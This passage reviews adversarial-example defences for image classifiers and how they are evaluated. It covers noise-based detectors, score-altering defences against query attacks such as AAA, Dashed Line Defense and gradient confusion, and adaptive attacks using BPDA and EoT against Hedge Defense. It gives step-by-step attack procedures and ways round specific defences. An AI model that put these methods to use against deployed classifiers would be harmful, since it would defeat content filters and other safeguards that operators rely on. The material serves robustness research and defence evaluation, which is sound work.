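Both defences lose most of their gains. Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining robustness of 7.21% as nontrivial, with some justification. On the same six datasets, the most robust of the adversarially fine-tuned models averages 7.6% against ordinary PGD, and its clean accuracy is 34%, compared with ATAC's 57%. But the 7.21% is probably too high, because the attack took only ten steps and favoured images that triggered the gate strongly, even when a weaker trigger would have been enough. A real attacker could also try both strategies on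 each image and keep whichever worked. The test may have been slightly harder on TTC, because Su and Balogh set its counterattack radius to 2/255, half the usual value.

Earlier noise-based detectors had the same problem. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) added noise to an image and measured how the gaps between its logits changed, since noise tends to move the logits of an attacked image towards the true class. On CIFAR-10, this test caught 99% of adversarial examples with a 1% false alarm rate. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) then made adversarial examples with logits resembling those of ordinary images. The test caught fewer than 2.2% of these, even with a 5% false alarm rate.

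Hu and colleagues (2019) combined two tests. An ordinary image usually keeps its class under random noise, but a few gradient steps are enough to change that class. An adversarial example close to the boundary tends to fail the first test, and one far past the boundary tends to fail the second. Together, the tests cover both the FAB and the PGD patterns, but an attacker who knows them can look for a misclassified image that passes both. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) defeated this detector and the one by Roth and colleagues with attacks designed for each.

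Malik and colleagues have not yet run a comparable test on the gate they propose. To defeat it, an attacker would need an image that fools CLIP and whose embedding moves by less than 0.85 under strong noise. The attacker can include this distance in the gradient calculation and use EoT to handle the random noise. The system would then classify the image with plain CLIP, without a counterattack.

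## Disturbing attackers who can only query the model

An attacker without access to a model's weights has to build an adversarial example by trial and error, submitting hundreds or thousands of altered images and reading the model's answers. A defender can disrupt this search by making these answers misleading, and may then never have to correct a finished adversarial example. Some defenders add noise to each submitted image, and others alter the scores the model returns.

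### How a query attack uses the scores

An attacker who receives a score for each class follows the margin

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over c ≠ y of f_c(x),

which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. The attack has succeeded once the margin falls below zero. Square and other random-search attacks propose one small change after another and keep only those that lower the margin.

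Other query attacks, such as NES and Bandit, estimate a gradient. They add a small random change μu to the image x, compute [m(x + μu) − m(x)]/μ · u and average the result over several draws of u. They then step in the direction that lowers the margin. Both kinds of attack depend on the difference between two margins. This difference is usually small, so a little noise can hide it.

Suppose a proposal lowers the true margin by 0.01, and the defender's noise makes each returned margin vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two returned margins then has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028. The probability that the attacker wrongly concludes the proposal raised the margin is Φ(−0.01/0.028), or about 36%. Submitting each image M times and averaging the returned margins divides the standard deviation by √M.

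| Submissions of each image | Wrong comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 22 | 5% |
| 44 | 1% |

Reducing the errors to 5% therefore takes 22 times as many queries. These errors harm the attack most when few proposals are useful. If one proposal in ten lowers the margin by 0.01 and the rest raise it by the same amount, an attacker who doesn't average keeps about five harmful changes for every useful one. If the attacker instead submits each image 44 times and averages the results, useful changes outnumber harmful ones by about twelve to one.

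The attacker can also propose larger changes. If a proposal moves the margin by 0.05 instead of 0.01, a single comparison is wrong only 4% of the time. But large random changes are less likely to help, and they make gradient estimates less accurate.

### Small noise on every submitted image

In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) added Gaussian noise to each image before classifying it. When the noise had a standard deviation σ of 0.01, the margin's standard deviation averaged 0.04 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. This is twice the value in the example above, so the attacker would need four times as many repetitions. The table gives their results, with attack success averaged over six query attacks with an L2 limit of 5.

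| Noise σ | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Attack success on ImageNet, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.34% | 76.13% | 87.9% |
| 0.001 | 91.33% | 76.10% | 29.5% |
| 0.01 | 90.57% | 75.47% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 87.56% | 73.91% | not reported |

Three of the six attacks use only the predicted label. Input noise disturbs these too, because they spend most of their queries close to the decision boundary. In tests of four such attacks on CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 changed the label for 25% of the attackers' queries on average, but for only 2.1% of ordinary images.

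*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports much less favourable results with stronger noise. Its standard noise level is σ = 0.02, about as strong as the uniform noise Wu and colleagues used. The table gives the success rate of the Square attack with an L-infinity radius of 0.05 (about 13/255) and up to 10,000 queries. The attacker chose the step size and number of repetitions that worked best.

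| Defence | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Attack success, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60% | 98.0% | 74.90% | 100% |
| Noise, σ = 0.02 | 93.60% | 88.4% | 73.00% | 89.9% |
| Noise, σ = 0.05, on a model fine-tuned with noise | 92.40% | 62.2% | 71.15% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 50.1% | 61.60% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training and noise, σ = 0.05 | 87.40% | 27.0% | 58.15% | 61.4% |

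Noise alone stops few of these attacks, but it helps a lot when combined with adversarial training. Byun and colleagues did not test the Square attack, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues also argue that the earlier work overestimated how well small noise defends a model because it ignored attackers who take larger steps. When NES used steps as large as the noise (0.01), it almost always succeeded on CIFAR-10.

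They support this with theorems in which the effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the attacker's steps. The theorems give upper bounds on the attacker's errors and on how slowly the attack converges, but Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense* that a guarantee for the defender would require lower bounds.

### Attackers who average their queries

Averaging leaves the attacker fewer queries for new proposals. Qin and colleagues tested this with a fixed total of 10,000 queries and noise of 0.02. On CIFAR-10, Square succeeded on 69.9% of images with one submission per proposal, 83.8% with five and 87.9% with ten. On ImageNet, the figures were 64.7%, 80.0% and 82.9%. Averaging did not help every attack. The success rate of NES on ImageNet fell from 23.8% to 21.9% because it had fewer steps left. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect, but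 an attacker can choose Square, for which averaging works well.

Byun and colleagues tested averaging with HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only labels. The attacker submits each image several times and takes the most common label. The table gives the success rate on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.01.

| Total queries | Each image submitted once | Each image submitted repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 times) |
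| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 times) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 times) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 times) |

Byun and colleagues emphasise the smaller budgets, where repetition does not pay. With 200,000 queries, though, it raises the attacker's success rate by half.

They also argue that averaging cannot recover the model's true output, because the average output over noisy images differs from the output for the noise-free image. In their example, the noisy average of F(x) = xᵀx is too high by dσ², where d is the number of pixel values. But this error is the same for every image, so it cancels when the attacker compares two images. Real networks are more complicated, but the attacker does not need the noise-free output. The finished adversarial example has to fool the model with noise added, so the noisy average is the better guide.

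### Scores that lead the search the wrong way

A defender can also alter the scores after the model has classified the image. The predicted label stays the same, so clean accuracy does not suffer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, designed a defence of this kind, known as AAA, that reverses the trend that the attacker follows. They divide the possible margins into intervals of length τ and, in the linear version, report

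m_reported = 2a − m,

where m is the margin of the predicted class over the runner-up, measured in logits, and a is the midpoint of the interval that contains m. With τ = 6, the results are as follows.

| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 6.1 | 11.9 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 |

A search that lowers the true margin from 6.1 to 5.9 appears to have made a lot of progress. After that, each step towards the decision boundary raises the reported margin, so the attacker rejects it. To escape, the attacker needs a single proposal that lowers the true margin by nearly six and changes the predicted class.

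Chen and colleagues adjust the logits in 100 small optimisation steps, which approximate the reversed margin and bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, the Square attack lowered accuracy from 94.78% to 0.09% with a radius of 8/255 and 2,500 queries. With AAA, accuracy under attack was 80.59%, compared with 49.15% for random input noise and 67.44% for an adversarially trained model.

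An attacker who suspects the reversal can search for higher margins instead. With 100 queries, this lowered the defended model's accuracy to 57.31%, compared with 81.36% under the ordinary attack. Chen and colleagues propose a second version that adds a sine wave to the true margin, so that neither searching for higher margins nor searching for lower ones reliably works. This version kept accuracy at 76.41% under the reversed attack.

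Fu and colleagues defeated much of this protection by changing direction whenever the search stopped making progress. They used ImageNet images that the model had classified correctly, a radius of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, whereas Chen and colleagues had given their adaptive attackers only 100. On the RegNet-Y network, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5% for the sine version and from 79.9% to 17.5% for the linear one.

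Fu and colleagues propose a mapping with many jumps, which they call Dashed Line Defense. They divide each interval into narrow strips. In alternate strips, the reported margin falls as the true margin falls, and in the others it rises. For an interval that starts at 0, with τ = 6, a true margin m becomes either

1.8 + 0.7m or 1.8 − 0.3m,

depending on the strip. The attacker's comparison is then unreliable in both directions. Under the most effective of four search strategies, accuracy on RegNet-Y was 66.3%, compared with 41.5% for the sine version of AAA. However, that strategy, which sometimes accepts worse proposals at random, left even the undefended model with 61.5%. It is a weak attack, so 66.3% is probably well above the defence's worst case.

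None of the four strategies uses the formula itself. In the example, the first expression always gives at least 1.8 and the second at most 1.8, so an attacker who knows the settings can tell which one applies and solve for m. A reported margin of 4.6 and one of 0.6 both correspond to a true margin of 4. The linear version of AAA has the same weakness, because applying its formula twice returns the original margin. These defences therefore rely on keeping their settings secret, and an attacker might be able to estimate them from the jumps in the returned scores.

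### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, choose the altered scores with the help of the model's gradients. If f is the true margin between the two leading probabilities and f̃ is the reported one, the defender looks for scores that minimise

⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩,

the inner product of the two gradients with respect to the image. The smaller it is, the further the reported scores lead the attacker away from the direction that lowers the true margin. The procedure has four steps:

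1. Classify the image and compute how each logit responds to changes in the pixel values.
2. Use these derivatives to calculate which dependence of the reported margin on the logits would be most misleading.
3. Search for probabilities that come close to this dependence, while limiting the sum of the absolute changes to 0.5. On ImageNet, change only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling.
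4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and restore the original top class if it has changed.

The defence needs no retraining and adds about 15% to inference time. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 99.38% of images with no defence, 80.52% with input noise, 43.41% with the sine version of AAA and 30.71% with gradient confusion.

The theory behind the method predicts a smaller effect. For very small random proposals, the attacker's comparison is wrong with probability θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Javeri and colleagues measured an average angle of about 25° to 28° during attacks on CIFAR-10, so roughly 15% of comparisons would be wrong. Repeating a query does not correct these errors, because the defence always gives the same answer for the same image. But about 85% of comparisons would still be right,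 so the search should slow down rather than stop.

The results look more like a search that stops making progress. Successful attacks took an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 on the undefended model, so almost all the successes came near the start. Jumps in the reported scores between neighbouring images may trap the search, as in AAA. Javeri and colleagues' derivation would miss such jumps, because they assume that the altered logits respond to the pixels in the same way as the original ones. They justify this by keeping the scores close to the originals, but two functions with similar values can have very different slopes.

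The altered scores are also less useful to honest users. On ImageNet, the absolute changes in class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, more than the nominal limit of 0.5. The defence therefore moved about 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. The sum for AAA was 0.28.

To test attackers who adapt, Javeri and colleagues combined Square with EoT and PendulumAttack. EoT here means averaging ten answers to the same query. PendulumAttack reverses the direction of the search when progress stalls, like the attack by Fu and colleagues. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) introduced PendulumAttack to defeat AAA, and also proposes a defence that multiplies all the logits by a random factor, which changes the confidence scores but not the ranking of the classes. The table gives the attacks' success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images with a vision transformer. Lower rates are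 better for the defender.

| Defence | EoT | PendulumAttack | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine version | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

Gradient confusion has the lowest figure in the last column, but ordinary Square with an L-infinity limit did better against it on the same network, succeeding on 33.83% of images. EoT probably did worse because averaging identical answers wastes queries. PendulumAttack targets AAA and EoT targets random defences, so neither is designed for gradient confusion. All the tests also stopped at 1,000 queries, a tenth of the number Qin and colleagues allowed.

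### Attacks that avoid the scores

Like the anti-adversary defence, altering the scores leaves the decision boundary where it was, so neither stops label-only attacks such as RayS. Fu and colleagues state that their defence makes no difference against these attacks. Chen and colleagues argue that label-only attacks are too slow to be a serious threat, since they need thousands of queries where Square may need only dozens. But in Byun and colleagues' ImageNet tests with no defence, the label-only attack HopSkipJump succeeded on 64.0% of images after 5,000 queries and 99.6% after 20,000. Input noise of 0.01 reduced the second figure to 8.4%, while a defence that alters only the scores would leave it at 99.6%.

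Attackers can also avoid using the target model's scores by computing adversarial examples on a different model and submitting those, because examples that fool one model often fool others. The attacker then needs few queries or none. Chen and colleagues exclude such transfer attacks from their claims, and Qin and colleagues leave them out, arguing that attackers rarely have the target model's training data. Byun and colleagues tested the Subspace attack, which uses gradients from substitute models to guide its queries. With 20,000 queries, it succeeded on 100% of ImageNet images without a defence, 61.2% with noise of 0.01, and 42.4% with noise and adversarial training. QueryNet, an attack that trains a substitute on the target's answers, lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model with AAA to 49.63%, compared with 80.59% under Square.

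### When attackers really are limited to queries

The assumption that attackers can only query the model is most reasonable for a paid online service that runs a privately trained model on its own servers and returns confidence scores. The operator can charge for queries, limit their number and look for accounts that submit many similar images. An operator who has no use for detailed scores can withhold them.

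The assumption that attackers can only query the model fails for a model inside a phone app, because the attacker can extract the weights and compute gradients. It is also weak for a service built on public weights such as CLIP's, because attackers can prepare adversarial examples on their own copy. A content filter that only accepts or rejects uploads never shows the attacker a score, so manipulating scores cannot help, though input noise may.

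Even for a paid service, the protection depends on the price of a query. In the worked example, averaging increases the number of queries an attack needs from 1,000 to 22,000. At one dollar per thousand images, the attacker's bill would rise from $1 to $22. Detecting repeated queries could deter the attacker more, but Qin and colleagues note that an attacker can spread them over a long period, which forces the operator to store and compare a long history of images.

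## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows about it

The main tests by Wu and colleagues used attackers who knew nothing about Hedge Defense, but a real attacker may have read the paper on it. A good test lowers the measured robust accuracy as far as the attack radius allows. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, however many others have failed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore advise researchers who have finished a defence to try as hard as they can to break it.

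### Four tests in order

Croce and colleagues extended this advice to defences that run an optimisation at test time. Their recommendations amount to four tests:

1. Compute adversarial examples on the static model and submit them to the defended one. It counts against the defence if the defended model does no better than the static model on these images. A higher accuracy does not yet settle anything.
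2. Run query attacks on the defended system, so that every reply includes the effect of the defence. It counts against the defence if they lower its accuracy to that of the static model. If they do more damage than gradient attacks, the gradient attacks are probably faulty.
3. Run a strong gradient attack through the whole defence, using BPDA and EoT where necessary. The defence has no value against such an attacker if its accuracy falls to the static model's or below.
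4. Work out how this particular defence could go wrong and design an attack to exploit that weakness. The same standard applies as for the gradient attack.

An image should count as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack tested. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend this because a real attacker can choose the best attack for each image. The tester also needs an equally thorough attack designed for the static model, or the comparison will favour whichever model was attacked less well.

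### Transferring attacks without transferring clean images

The obvious transfer test, which runs AutoAttack on the static model and submits the returned images to the defended model, can overstate the defence's robustness. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image unchanged if its attacks fail or if the static model had already misclassified it. This is harmless when testing the static model, whose prediction for the original image is already known. In a transfer test, the defended model receives a clean image in these cases, and a correct classification counts as resisting an attack.

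One CIFAR-10 network tested by Wu and colleagues has an accuracy of 89.48% on clean images and 63.24% under AutoAttack. The attack fails on 63.24% of the images, and the network misclassifies another 10.52% without any attack, so nearly 74% of the images in the transfer test are clean and only 26% are adversarial examples.

This favours the defence in two ways. The test leaves out images near the decision boundary on which the attack failed, and these are the ones Hedge Defense is most likely to misclassify. The defence may also correct some images that the static model misclassified before any attack, and no attacker has tried to prevent this.

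Croce and colleagues measured the effect on Hedge Defense. With AutoAttack's default behaviour, the defended model scored 69.2%. When they submitted the images with the highest loss instead, it scored 65.9%. The static model scored 63.0%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the choice of images to return. (Their appendix names a larger network at this point, but the figures match those for the smaller one.)

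The same problem affected a defence by Kang and colleagues (2021), which passes a TRADES model's features through a layer that solves a differential equation. The static model scored 53.9%. The defended model scored 60.9% on images from AutoAttack but only 52.2% on the highest-loss images from APGD.

To save the highest-loss images, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Attack every image, including those the static model already misclassifies.
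2. After each step, compute the loss at the current point. If it is higher than the best so far, store the image and its loss.
3. Continue through all the steps, even after the model makes a mistake.
4. Return the stored image, whether or not it fools the static model.
5. Repeat with other losses and starting points, and submit all the results to the defended model.

The choice of loss matters because different losses lead to different images. For Kang's defence, Croce and colleagues used cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner margin and a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) that aims at particular wrong classes. The basic DLR loss is

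−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a defence cannot weaken the attack just by rescaling its outputs.

### Querying the defended system

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Croce and colleagues report a query attack on a system with Hedge Defense in place. One obstacle is computing time, since Hedge Defense takes 46 times as long per query as the static model. Wu's group needed 20 to 30 hours to run Square or RayS against the static model on 10,000 images, so testing the defence on even 1,000 images would take about four to six days on the same hardware.

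This test would still be useful because a query attack needs no gradient, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the defence. An attacker could submit each candidate several times and keep only those that fool the system repeatedly. Fu and colleagues note that most research on adaptive attacks has assumed full access to the model, leaving adaptive query attacks largely unexplored.

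### How earlier defences hid their gradients

A gradient attack can fail even though adversarial examples exist, if the gradient does not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the design of the defence, and distinguish three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values. The defence may also be differentiable but jump so much that its local slope is a poor guide.
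- Stochastic gradients change from one random draw to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence repeats a calculation many times, so that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Ordinary adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

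PixelDefend, one of the seven, is a close precedent for Hedge Defense. It searches near the received image for a version to which a generative model assigns a higher probability, then classifies the result. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a conventionally trained classifier. They thought an attack through the whole defence was impractical because differentiating through so many steps took a lot of computation and made the gradient vanish. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid this calculation and lowered the accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

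### BPDA and EoT for Hedge Defense

Let M(x′, r) be the image that Hedge Defense produces from a received image x′ and a random start r. The attacker wants the model to misclassify this output, so the objective is to maximise the average over r of

L(f(M(x′, r)), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε_a,

where x is the original image and y its true label. One step of the attack works as follows:

1. Draw m random starts and run Hedge Defense on the current image x′ from each of them. This gives m defended images.
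2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the true label y at each defended image.
3. Average the m gradients. This is the EoT part.
4. Apply the averaged gradient to x′ as if it had been computed there. This is the BPDA part.
5. Move x′ one step in the direction in which the loss rises, and project it back to within ε_a of the original.

The attacker uses the defended images only to compute the gradient, then submits x′. The system applies its own defence to x′ with a new random start.

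BPDA runs the real defence in the forward direction and uses a substitute only when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute is the identity function. Using it assumes that a small change to x′ changes the defended image by the same amount. Because the gradient is approximate, the attack may need more steps to produce an adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in the forward direction as well made the attack much weaker or useless.

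Wu and colleagues reached the same approximation by differentiating the defence. The exact derivative contains 1 plus a sum of second derivatives of the summed loss. They dropped this sum because they found it was very small and took a lot of computation.

Their derivation leaves out the sign function, and including it changes the argument. Each step of Hedge Defense raises or lowers a value by exactly 4/255, and the defender's limits move with x′, so a tiny increase in a value of x′ normally raises the same value in the defended image by the same amount. The identity is then the exact local derivative, except at the ends of the brightness range. It does not capture the jumps that occur when a small change to x′ reverses the direction of a later step.

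The two-class example used earlier shows what the attacker misses by averaging the gradients. The decision boundary is at 0.5, and the defence moves the input by 1, up or down depending on which side of the boundary its random start falls. Suppose an attacker has moved an input from 1.1 to 0.2. The defended input ends at 1.2 35% of the time, which gives the right answer, and at −0.8 otherwise. If the attacker moves the input down to 0.1, both end points move down by 0.1, and the chance of a right answer falls to 30%. Averaging the gradients captures the movement of the end points but not the change in probability. At 0.2 it gives a slope of −3.9 for the average loss, but the true slope is −7.8. The direction is correct here, so the attack works. In a real network, the two effects could point in different directions, and the attack might then miss adversarial examples.

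Athalye and others introduced EoT in 2017, and the 2018 paper applied it to defences that change the input at random. For a smooth function, the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate the gradient by averaging over a few random draws. Averaging four draws halves the random error of a single draw but takes four times as much computation. One of the nine defences resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". With EoT, Athalye and colleagues lowered its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

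Croce and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers at each attack step, which shows how much of an apparent gain comes from randomness. If the gradient at the final image is not enough, they also suggest averaging the gradients at the images the defence produces along the way.

### The test by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues first tried adding one step of the defence after every step of the attack, and robust accuracy rose to more than 80%. This attack applies the defender's changes to the same image the attacker is trying to make harmful, so the defence partly undoes the attack as it proceeds. The high accuracy therefore shows that the attack was badly designed. Wu and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as a reason to leave the defence out of the main tests.

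They then attacked the whole defence with the BPDA procedure above, using one random start per step. The underlying model was RST, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues (2019). PGD on the static model reduced its accuracy to 63.17%, while the defended model kept 66.38% on the same examples. The defence-aware attack lowered the defended model's accuracy to 65.78%, reducing the defence's gain from 3.21 points to 2.61.

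The single defence-aware attack was less effective than the combination of nine attacks that ignored the defence, under which the same defended model's worst-case accuracy was 63.10%. The comparison with 63.17% is also generous to the defence, because the static model's own worst-case accuracy was 60.08%.

Wu's group also argue that Hedge Defense does not rely on obfuscated gradients, because it shows none of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list:

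- On the TRADES model, a single gradient step leaves the defended model with 68.21% accuracy, while PGD lowers it to 58.99%.
- The gradient attacks PGD and Carlini-Wagner do more damage than the query attacks Square and RayS.
- An attack without a limit on its size always succeeds.
- Random points within the attack radius do no more harm than ordinary random noise.
- A larger attack radius makes attacks more successful.

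The comparisons of PGD with single-step and query attacks use adversarial examples computed on the static model. They suggest that the static model has useful gradients, as expected of an adversarially trained network, but they cannot show whether an attacker can follow the gradient of the complete system. The random noise at the start of Hedge Defense also makes its gradients stochastic, but Wu and colleagues say that the stochastic gradient category does not apply. They tested EoT only on the version that adds noise without taking gradient steps.

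### The test by Croce and colleagues

Croce and colleagues attacked Hedge Defense on 1,000 images, using APGD with the targeted DLR loss and combining BPDA with four EoT draws. They targeted five wrong classes in turn, with 50 steps for each. To save time, they computed the attacks on a five-step version of the defence, then tested the results on the full 20-step version. They also tested adversarial examples computed on the static model, and counted an image as correct only if the defence classified it correctly under both attacks.

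| Static model | Static accuracy | Hedge Defense, attack on static model | Hedge Defense, attack on five-step version | Hedge Defense, worst case of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| RST | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

The gains of 2.9 to 9.1 points under plain transfer almost disappear. Wu's group found that the benefit of the defence levels off after a few steps, so a five-step version is a good substitute.

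Both groups tested RST, so the model cannot explain the disagreement. Plain transfer gave similar results too: 66.38% in the original test and 65.5% in the re-test. The large difference appears only when the attacker accounts for the defence, with 65.78% in one case and 59.2% in the other. Several features of the re-test could have contributed:

- The attack had five target classes instead of a single general objective.
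- Four draws per step gave a steadier gradient than one.
- APGD reduces its step size as it goes. PGD keeps a step of 4/255, half the attack radius, so a misleading gradient near the end can spoil the result.
- The re-test took the worst result of two attacks for each image.

Croce and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Their attack also used far more computation than the original defence-aware attack. Each of its 250 steps required four draws, and each draw required five gradient calculations for the defence and one for the attack, which makes 6,000 gradient calculations per image. The original attack would have needed 420 if it used 20 steps, as the ordinary PGD attack did.

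The re-test is strong evidence that most of the gain on these models depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence, but weaker evidence that the defence does harm. The fall from 63.0% to 61.0% is 20 images out of 1,000, and the other two models show no fall. However, the attack used an approximate gradient and only four draws, so a better attack might lower the defended accuracy further. An attacker who can resubmit an image would also have an advantage that this test does not measure.

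### Designing an attack for one defence

BPDA and EoT are general tools and may miss a defence's weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences. For each one, they read the paper for possible weaknesses, tested these ideas and built an attack around what they found. They argued that a claim of improved robustness needs a strong adaptive test behind it, but did not conclude that the underlying techniques were worthless.

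Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try to defeat Hedge Defense by looking for a region where the model misclassifies every image, or for a point where the output for the true class is steeper than that for the wrong class. They consider both harder than finding a single misclassified image. But the attacker needs neither, because it is enough that the particular changes Hedge Defense makes usually end in a misclassification.

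An attacker could also exploit the defence's own mistakes by starting from failed attacks on the static model, which tend to lie near the decision boundary, and choosing those that the defence most often causes to be misclassified. In the re-test of the Gowal model, at least 20 images that the static model had classified correctly under attack were misclassified with the defence in place.

### What the same computation could buy

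Hedge Defense makes inference take 46 times as long. A defender willing to accept that could instead use a larger adversarially trained network. The two options can be roughly compared because Wu and colleagues tested two networks of different sizes from Gowal and colleagues (2020), both trained with extra data.

| Option | Time per image, relative to the smaller network | Clean accuracy | Worst case over nine attacks on the static model |
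|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 1 | 89.48% | 63.22% |
| Smaller network with Hedge Defense | 46 | 89.16% | 65.70% |
| Larger network | about 7 | 91.10% | 66.15% |

The figure of 7 is an estimate from the networks' dimensions. The smaller network has 28 layers and a width factor of 10, and the larger has 70 layers and a width factor of 16. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of the width. The actual time also depends on hardware.

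The larger network does slightly better than the smaller one with Hedge Defense, even when the attacker ignores the defence, and it also improves clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was measured by attacking the system the defender would use, and Hedge Defense loses its advantage under such attacks. The larger network takes more compute to train and needs more memory, whereas Hedge Defense can be added to an existing model. This matters to a defender who cannot train a new model, but only if the defence provides a worthwhile gain.

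Croce and colleagues suggest that heavy computation could become an advantage if the defence increased the attacker's computation even more than the defender's. In their test, the defence increased the attacker's gradient calculations from 250 to 6,000, a factor of 24, but the defender's time by a factor of 46. Athalye and colleagues reject attack time as a measure of robustness. They consider two defences with the same accuracy equally robust, even if one takes ten times as long to attack.

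### Signs of a faulty test

Some results make sense only if the attack has failed for a technical reason. The table lists common signs of this, with examples from the defences discussed so far and from thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Thermometer encoding is one of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined.

| Sign | Likely problem | Example |
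|---|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | The longer attack gets stuck or follows a poor gradient | Label consistency by Shi and colleagues |
| Transferred examples do more damage than a direct gradient attack | The defence hides its gradients | Thermometer encoding: 67% accuracy under transfer, 80% under the direct attack |
| A defence-aware attack does less damage than an unaware one | The aware attack has the wrong objective or method | The first attempt on Hedge Defense, with accuracy above 80% |
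| PGD does more damage than AutoAttack | AutoAttack has returned clean images | Transfer tests of Hedge Defense |
| More attack steps raise accuracy | The attack is improving against a different model | Hedge Defense on ImageNet: 34.42% after 10 steps, 34.71% after 100 |

Carlini and colleagues recommend further checks. With a very large attack radius, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing or below. Doubling the number of attack steps should make little difference; if it makes more, the attack had not finished. The tester should also attack a similar model without the defence to make sure that the attack works. Passing these checks does not prove that a test is sound, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using their list as a substitute for thinking about the particular defence.

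### Recent practice and the use of defence-unaware tests

Papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in how thoroughly they test new defences. Su and Balogh designed attacks against their own CLIP defence and reported that these removed most of its gain. Javeri and colleagues used the more successful of two adaptive query attacks for their main result, but neither attack was designed for their defence.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents SAFER, which combines randomly altered views of each image with a model that adapts during testing. Its main tests use transferred attacks, meaning adversarial examples made on a separate model. When the attacker instead averaged gradients over eight new sets of random changes at each step, SAFER kept only a small advantage over the same adaptive model without SAFER. The paper therefore limits its claim to transferred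 attacks and describes defence against a fully adaptive attacker as an open problem.

Malik and colleagues, by contrast, tested their gate for CLIP only against attackers who know the public model but not the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this kind of attacker, because resisting one is the bare minimum and gives little evidence of how a defence will fare against later attacks. Their objection is strongest when researchers present the result as general robustness, and weaker when they limit the claim to adversarial examples already prepared on a public model. Even then, the protection may not last, since attackers can learn about the defence from a publication or by querying the system.

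A defence-unaware test has other uses. It can rule out a weak defence with little effort, since a method that fails against existing attacks does not need a more demanding test. It can reveal properties of the attacks, such as how close FAB leaves its images to the decision boundary. It can also check a reimplementation. Croce and colleagues reproduced the published gains of Hedge Defense, so the fall in accuracy under their own attack is less likely to come from an error in their reimplementation.
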